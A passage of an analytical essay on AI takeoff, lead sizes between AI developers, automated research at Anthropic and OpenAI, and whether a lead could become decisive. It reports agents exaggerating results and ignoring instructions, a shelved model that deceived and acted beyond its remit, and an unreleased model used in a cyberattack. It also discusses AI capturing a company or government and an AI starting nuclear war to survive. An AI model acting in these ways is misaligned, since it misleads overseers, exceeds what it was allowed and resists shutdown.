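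Automation raises p because, once AI does the research, a better AI is also a better research workforce. Epoch AI's essay on software progress describes the same threshold in terms of returns to research. If doubling cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. With a fixed number of human researchers, returns of 1 correspond to a p of 0, and returns of 2 to a p of 0.5. If AI takes over the research and its effort rises in proportion to its ability, p rises to 1 and 1.5 respectively. Returns above 1 would therefore produce an explosion, provided compute doesn't hold the research back.

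Published estimates of the returns lie on both sides of 1, and the need for compute raises the threshold for an explosion. If research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, automating the labour adds 0.5 to p instead of 1, so the returns have to be above 2.

However, AI researchers also run on compute, so a developer with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments. In the model, m then rises from 0.5 to 1, and a follower with a tenth of the compute takes 10 times as long as the leader instead of 3.2 times. Epoch AI expects this effect to become important within a few years, and thinks it could widen the gap in ability even if the developers' compute ratio stays the same.

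### Rivals that learn from the leader

The second model adds spillover, which is what the follower learns from the leader. The leader's ability, L, grows at a rate g. The follower's ability, F, grows at a rate r through its own work, and spillover adds k times the gap between them, so dF/dt = r·F + k·(L − F). If k is 1 a year and L stays constant, spillover alone would close about 63% of the gap in a year.

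The follower eventually settles at k/(k + g − r) of the leader's ability, wherever it starts. Its lag is how long ago the leader was at that level. The table starts with g = 1, r = 0.3 and k = 1 a year. In the first model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a growth rate of about 0.3 if p is 1 and m is 0.5.

| Case | g | r | k | Follower's share of the leader's ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
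| Starting case | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 59% | 6.4 months |
| Only the leader's research becomes twice as fast | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 37% | 6.0 months |
| Both developers' research becomes twice as fast | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 42% | 5.3 months |
| Both developers' research becomes seven times as fast | 7 | 2.1 | 1 | 17% | 3.0 months |
| Research and spillover both become seven times as fast | 7 | 2.1 | 7 | 59% | 0.9 months |

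If research becomes seven times as fast but spillover doesn't speed up, the follower's lag falls by more than half, but its ability drops from 59% to 17% of the leader's. Most of that drop comes in the first three months, which leave the follower at about 27%. In Kokotajlo's corrected model of public and private ideas, a lag can also shrink while the capability gap widens. If spillover speeds up as much as research, the follower stays at 59% of the leader's ability and is less than a month behind.

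The lag is a poor warning sign in this model. When only the leader's research speeds up, the follower's ability relative to the leader's falls by more than a third, but its lag gets slightly shorter. The same capability gap can also occur with very different lags. The follower settles at 42% of the leader's ability if spillover is half as strong and research stays at its original pace, with a lag of 10.5 months, or if both developers' research doubles in speed, with a lag of 5.3 months.

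The result therefore depends heavily on whether automated research also speeds up spillover. It plausibly would, because AI systems could help a follower reconstruct a method from a few public clues, write the software and run the tests. A follower can also rent the leader's AI for its own research, as Alibaba did when it used Claude to help build its training systems.

But other parts of the process would speed up less. If research became ten times as fast, people wouldn't change jobs ten times as often, and a follower would still have to train a model before it benefited from most new methods. The leader can also keep its best automated researcher for its own use. If p is above 1, the leader's growth rate keeps rising, and with constant spillover the follower's share of the leader's ability shrinks towards zero, as does its lag in time.

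### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation inside a leading developer. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how developers divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

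A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the tasks on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of the work from general instructions and people only supervise.

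By this method, AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The share that Claude led had been under 1% in February. A follower whose AI was six months behind, and who couldn't use anyone else's, might have been in August where Anthropic was in February, with AI leading almost none of its research. That makes a six-month lag look more serious than it did when developers relied on human researchers. But the comparison is rough, because followers can rent stronger models and Claude was judging its own contribution.

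The share of work AI does is also different from how much it speeds up the whole. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be much larger, because AI helps with most of the other work too. It could also be smaller if people have to spend a long time checking AI's work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

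Claude was also getting better at deciding what to do next. In an internal test based on difficult moments in real research sessions, it matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Research consists largely of such decisions, though choosing well at one step is easier than completing a project that requires hundreds of them.

Tests of whole research projects show that AI agents still fall well short of human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper, and they could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement,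 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' reports made these results sound better than they were.

This was only one method, and a developer's AI doesn't need to find that particular one. If agents tried a thousand problems, a few successes could be valuable though most attempts failed. But someone would have to identify the successes, which is harder when the agents exaggerate their results.

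*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on broader questions. Two came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, which the original authors reviewed and rejected. Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' full records and found that the agents had sometimes ignored instructions. Two case studies are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that agents were much better at the engineering than at the judgement a good paper requires.

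These failures are compatible with Anthropic's figures. A company's researchers can choose the problem, hand most of the work to AI and discard bad results, whereas the agents in the experiments had to do every step themselves. As long as automated research depends on this kind of guidance, a developer with strong human researchers will get more out of the same AI. That helps the richest developers, which can pay the most for those researchers.

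### Whether research has become faster

The evaluation organisation METR had unusual access when it examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates:

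| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasons, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

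Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if overall progress really has doubled in speed, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment. Training compute and better software both contribute to progress, so if compute grows no faster than before, software must provide all the extra progress. For example, if compute quadruples and software becomes ten times as efficient each year, doubling the overall pace requires software to progress about 2.6 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

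Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that compute and labour matter about equally, which means m is 0.5 in the first model. Labour then must grow by the square of the gain in software progress, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so more and more help is needed to keep up the pace. Cotra therefore suggests that each researcher may now be getting about ten times as much done. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

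On the same assumptions, a follower with a tenth of Anthropic's compute and a tenth of its effective research labour would find improvements at a tenth of the pace if it had to find them all itself. In practice the gap would be smaller, because the follower could copy methods and would have AI help too, even if that help was not as good.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, uses a different measure of progress, pretraining loss, which is how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while newer models are below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

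In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the new pace continued, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range in five or six months.

More compute alone would not normally produce such a change. Under the usual scaling laws, including the one Gundlach and colleagues used, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should make the curve flatten. OpenAI may have found better training methods, used much more compute, or both. The curve can't show how much AI contributed to either.

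A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean a sevenfold change in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model, o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, mostly because o3 had more reinforcement learning. The row for a sevenfold speed-up in the second model is therefore an extreme case for comparison, not an estimate of what happened at OpenAI.

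Reasoning models are another explanation for faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, and that two trends, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted those three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, an index of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. A switch to a better kind of model can therefore speed up progress even if people still do all the research.

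That explanation fits the past year less well, because METR's comparison period already includes the first year of reasoning models. The loss figures also count against it, since reasoning at length before answering doesn't lower a model's pretraining loss. Together, the two sets of figures make it likely that research at both leading developers sped up in 2026. The evidence that AI was the main cause is weaker, because it rests mostly on METR's judgement of material that others can't see.

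### What the figures cannot show about rivals

In the second model, the follower's position depends on g, r and k. METR's assessment covers only g, the leader's pace. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's figures show whether a follower's own research has doubled in speed or how much of the leaders' progress reaches other developers.

METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers. This doesn't establish that rivals have sped up less, because METR gives two other possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. In either case, the lower estimate would be weak evidence of how fast the others' research is going.

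Public releases can hide an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models could be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump, at Mythos. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. Anyone who measures a follower's lag by comparing public releases could therefore miss the period when the leader starts to widen its lead.

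Pretraining loss could make comparisons easier if developers all used the same test data. Pachocki proposes it as a common measure, and Lorica notes that Anthropic has now shared loss figures too. But Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that loss does not capture a large part of followers' progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%). A follower could have a much worse loss than the leader and make up part of the difference in later training.

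Better information about automation would also help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data consist mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how far developers have automated their work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that outsiders may find it hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out, because they depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

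The developers that know the most about automated AI research have a reason not to share it. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more. Both companies evidently believe that rivals could learn something from such data. If they are right, secrecy about automated research lowers k just as g is rising, and a gap widens fastest when both happen together.

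### The compute bottleneck

Cotra's calculation assumes that more research labour always helps, even if compute for experiments doesn't increase. Under that assumption, a hundred times as much labour makes software research ten times as fast. Sceptics object that researchers would run out of experiments to learn from long before labour grew that much. A million AI researchers waiting for the same few computers might achieve little more than a thousand would.

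The forecaster Tom Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, discusses how METR's findings affect this objection. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop behind an explosion into three stages, and asks whether the loop could accelerate with a fixed amount of compute:

| Stage | Davidson's view after METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Better AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
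| More labour increases total research effort | Slightly stronger, but compute could still become a bottleneck |
| More research effort produces better AI | Somewhat stronger |

The loop needs all three stages. The speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against the most extreme bottleneck view, which holds that extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute limits progress to several times today's pace, and a twofold speed-up is too small to test that. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

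METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic may also have had more compute for experiments, since its spending on computing grew enormously in 2026. If experiment compute rose faster than before, AI labour would have to account for less of the acceleration. Davidson mentions hiring and experiment compute as possible explanations that would weaken his conclusions.

A second version of the objection concerns training compute. Some innovations become more valuable as training runs grow, so part of the apparent progress in software may really come from larger runs. In a takeoff that relied on software alone, training runs would stop growing and that part would disappear. Epoch AI says existing models of an explosion ignore this and so overstate how likely one is. But many of these models also assume that software becomes only three times as efficient each year. Using Epoch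 AI's preferred figure of about ten times would raise estimates of the returns to research several-fold and make an explosion look more likely.

Epoch AI thinks these corrections make an explosion somewhat less likely overall, but its essay gives about a 15% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a year after AI takes over the research. If better data explain most of the recent gains, automated researchers might be able to keep producing them without larger training runs.

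Davidson thinks innovations that depend on scale matter less than this suggests. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he argues that their effect depends on how one measures progress in software. Comparing very old methods with new ones at a large scale would credit research with gains that came mostly from growing compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies instead measure progress every few months. Their compute grows much less in that time, so that growth can't explain much of the improvement they measure. He asks the companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

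A compute bottleneck would slow takeoff but not remove the leader's advantage. In the first model, a larger m means compute matters more and labour less. If m is 0.7, automating the labour adds only 0.3 to p, which makes an explosion less likely. But while people still do the research, a follower with a tenth of the compute takes 5 times as long as the leader, compared with 3.2 times when m is 0.5. Once AI does all the research, labour and experiments both depend on compute, and the follower takes 10 times as long whatever m is.

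The compute bottleneck helps the follower mainly by allowing more time for spillover. If the bottleneck stops research from becoming more than twice as fast, the follower in the second model has 42% of the leader's ability. Without it, research might become seven times as fast, leaving the follower with 17%. A compute bottleneck would therefore probably narrow the gap, but not close it between developers with very unequal compute.

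### Opposed forecasts

Recent progress has persuaded some forecasters that automation will come soon. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration at Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz cites another extrapolation, by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. Both extrapolations use trends that are only months old, but some sceptical forecasts have already turned out too low. For example, according to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

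Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Pachocki also thinks AI research could see similar progress, with a burst of major advances in pretraining possibly as soon as 2027.

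The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof, whereas testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment. The agents in Owen and Bye's test could run such experiments but still fell far short, which somewhat supports Erdil. The speed-up at Anthropic supports Patel because it suggests that AI can make research much faster before it can do whole projects alone.

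Both forecasts are about when the first developer will have such AI, and rivals would get it at different times. Suppose automated researchers make the leader's progress seven times as fast, and a follower needs another six months to build researchers as good. In those six months, the leader will make three and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace. How much of that progress reaches the follower in that time depends on spillover.

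## How large a gap would matter, and who would see it coming

Three and a half years' worth of extra progress would give the leader much better products than its follower, but it might not let the leader dominate anyone by force, which a decisive strategic advantage requires. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay contains the most detailed attempt to estimate how long a lead would have to be, and it relies on military history.

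### Why a shorter lead might be enough

Kokotajlo compares the strength of countries and alliances using the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He puts the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which under the usual formula gives them roughly a 15% chance of winning. He thinks that if all of 1939 Germany had travelled back to 1910, it would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of that year.

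These ratings are guesses, but the history of weapons gives them some support. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a battle between fighter planes built 30 years apart, the newer ones would win until they ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo concludes that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. In practice, rivals were never that far behind, so no country did.

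He then divides the 30 years by the speed of the AI transition relative to the Industrial Revolution. If AI transforms the world 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough. If it does so 100 times as fast, the leader would need a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months.

The reasoning is that the amount of progress matters, however long it takes. As a rough illustration, world output grows about 2.3-fold in 30 years at today's pace. The same growth would take just under five years if output doubled every four years, and about 14 months if it doubled every year.

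In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says that for much of human history, even a 30-year lead was probably not enough. That fits the idea that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, but he had no data to show that it shrinks in proportion. It may shrink less, because some parts of a war would speed up less than research. A leader that needed two years to build weapons factories would get little military use from a lead of 0.3 years.

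### Germany without its suppliers

One reader objected that Germany would have lost most of its strength by travelling to 1910, because its army depended on foreign trade, including goods that the Soviet Union supplied until 1941 and that Tsarist Russia could not have provided. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, and then used the industry there. The reader answered that Germany didn't have enough fuel and munitions in stock to do this, and that 1910 factories could not have made up the shortage. Kokotajlo accepted that this might be right.

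A real AI leader would be in a better position than the time travellers, because its technology would have developed alongside the suppliers it needs. It would lose them only if they refused to sell or somebody stopped them from selling. But its lead would also be much narrower than Germany's, because having one AI company 30 years ahead of the world would not put a country's steelworks, army and railways 30 years ahead.

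The reader also pointed to Afghanistan. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the war against the Soviet Union, which had ended in 1989. The United States had an enormous technological advantage and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but was not sure what it implied for AI. At the least, the example suggests that defeating an army may take a much smaller lead than controlling the country afterwards.

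### States and companies

Christiano accepts that a major power could gain a decisive lead but doubts that a company could, partly because a company would have to grow much more. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested half of world output as an upper limit on what a takeover requires, since anyone with that much could probably win by ordinary military force. To reach half, a country that produces a quarter of world output would have to grow threefold relative to everyone else, while a company that produces a thousandth would have to grow almost a thousandfold.

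States also have assets that make a modest AI advantage more dangerous. Another reader gives the example of an AI that becomes very good at choosing targets in a nuclear war. Many companies could build such a system, but only a country with a large nuclear arsenal could use it.

Kokotajlo answers that small groups often gain control of large ones. In his review, he imagines a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying and activism that new technology has made more effective, and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than by fighting a war against it. He usually also assumes that AI systems the corporation built or bought have already taken control of the corporation. If this is possible, the company needs enough of an advantage in persuasion and political skill to win over the people who already run a powerful state, but it doesn't need to grow a thousandfold.

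This is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 2019 claim to Christiano that governments would tax or nationalise a company that became too powerful by selling products. Both could be true if the company gained influence before officials felt threatened. There is some evidence that officials pay attention early. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns. But a government that can restrain today's companies might not be able to resist one whose AI was far better at politics than the government's advisers.

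Kokotajlo now thinks more about points of no return than about decisive advantages. After a point of no return, it is too late to prevent a bad outcome. A company or an AI system that captured a government could pass such a point long before it could win a war.

### Nuclear weapons as a limit

Even a country with half of the world's output might not be able to coerce one with nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, made this argument in a November 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited influence on the issues Russia cares about most, because pushing too hard could lead to nuclear war.

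To escape this limit, an AI leader would have to take away its rival's ability to strike back. It could try to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut communications between the rival's leaders and their forces, or build missile defences that stopped almost everything. Winter-Levy thinks submarines would be especially hard to find, because seawater blocks radar and modern submarines make very little noise. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

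Even very good AI might not let an attacker destroy all of a rival's submarines. Suppose the rival has ten at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60% of the time. At 99% per submarine, at least one still survives almost 10% of the time. A real attacker also could not be sure of these percentages, because nobody can test a first strike on the actual target.

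AI might help more with finding missile launchers that move by road, since militaries already collect more images than their analysts can study. But defenders have cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider cyberattacks on command networks perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, but an attacker couldn't fully test these in advance either.

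A country may also decide not to use its advantage. The United States had nuclear weapons for 49 months before the Soviet Union did, one of the longest lags in Bostrom's comparison. Winter-Levy notes that American leaders did not attack, partly because they didn't want another war and thought the public would not tolerate it. This example doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's claim, which is only about the ability to take over. But if a leader is able to attack and unwilling to do so, its rivals have more time to catch up.

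Deterrence leaves a leader many other ways to use its power, such as dominating markets or countries that have no nuclear weapons. It also works only on an attacker that has something to lose. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay argued that an AI that expected people to destroy it anyway might start a nuclear war for a chance to survive. The ability to strike back also does not protect against a company or an AI system that gains control of the government from inside.

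The time a rival has to protect itself depends on the speed of takeoff. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast other countries adapt. If the advantage comes first, those countries are vulnerable until they catch up. They would probably notice a leader filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, but they might miss one using better AI to analyse intelligence it already had.

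### How steady progress can look sudden

People outside a developer may also see steady progress as a series of jumps. Suppose a developer's best model starts at 100 points on some index and improves by two points every month. The developer releases its latest model every six months. The last column of the table shows what happens if it decides not to release the model from month 6:

| Month | Best model inside the developer | Best public model | Best public model if the developer withholds one |
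|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 106 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 112 | 112 | 100 |
| 9 | 118 | 112 | 100 |
| 12 | 124 | 124 | 124 |

The developer's staff never see a change of more than two points in a month. The public sees nothing between releases, then a jump of 12 points if releases are six months apart, or 24 if they are a year apart. If research becomes twice as fast and the release schedule stays the same, the jumps double.

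Safety testing adds a further delay. If testing takes three months, the model from month 6 comes out in month 9, when the staff have one that scores 118. The release narrows the staff's lead over the public from 18 points to six.

When several competing developers are at about the same level and release their models at different times, the public sees progress in smaller, more frequent steps. In a concentrated takeoff, no rival releases a similar model between the leader's releases, so what the public sees depends on one developer's schedule.

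Release delays also affect measured lags. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which had about the same score. But as Raschka points out, developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The lag between two developers' internal models is the lag between their releases, plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's. If Anthropic had used its model internally for six weeks before release and Moonshot had used its own for two, the internal lag would be 92 days.

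### Models that developers held back in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview shows how differently people can experience the same advance. Anthropic held it back because of its ability to find and exploit flaws in software. It gave early access to companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 more organisations with access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the public version, Claude Fable 5, which followed in June. The dates when each group could first use a model of this class were:

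| Group | Date in 2026 | Delay after Anthropic's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 24 February | None |
| Selected organisations | 7 April | 42 days |
| The public | 9 June | 105 days |

Even in June, the public didn't get all of the model's abilities. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected users can use, but it passes riskier requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, along with certain requests that could help a rival distil the model. Fable 5 was therefore a large improvement for ordinary programming, but it should have been a much smaller one for attacking computer systems.

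In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on an index of cyber ability. The April version was much stronger than an early internal version, so Anthropic's staff could see at least one intermediate step that the public couldn't use. Outsiders who compared only released models would therefore have seen a larger step than the staff did. Progress inside Anthropic may still not have been smooth, since the early version could itself have been a jump.

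Mythos surprised rival developers less than its public announcement might suggest. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.5 Pro well before the announcement, so its researchers already knew large improvements were possible.

OpenAI gave the public more warning about GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities, and that it would test the model further and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached this level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected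 systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI first offered it only to businesses, so that they could fix their own weaknesses.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model does without human help. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company shelved the model because it had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them first. These concerns were about the model's own behavior,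 whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what people might do with it.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Users therefore went straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, as in the last column of the first table. If GPT-6.1 was as good as people expected, OpenAI's staff had seen part of that improvement at least six weeks earlier.

The public knew about all of these models because their developers announced them or journalists found out. It learned of another OpenAI model through an accident. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named, played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later. It has since deactivated the model and added more monitoring of its AI agents. Evidently, even a frontier developer may not know what its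 most advanced systems are doing.

Careful releases can also hide a real jump. If a developer suddenly made a much better model, it could release a weakened version first and remove the restrictions over the following year, so customers would see only gradual improvement. Officials who had tested the full model would know about the jump, but a foreign government without access to it might not.

Takeoff can therefore be slow at the frontier and sudden for a rival, a government or the public. In 2026 the public waited 105 days for Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class. Kokotajlo estimates that a lead of 0.3 years, or about 110 days, would be decisive if AI were changing the world 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did. AI was not yet changing the world that fast, so the wait didn't give Anthropic anything close to a decisive lead.
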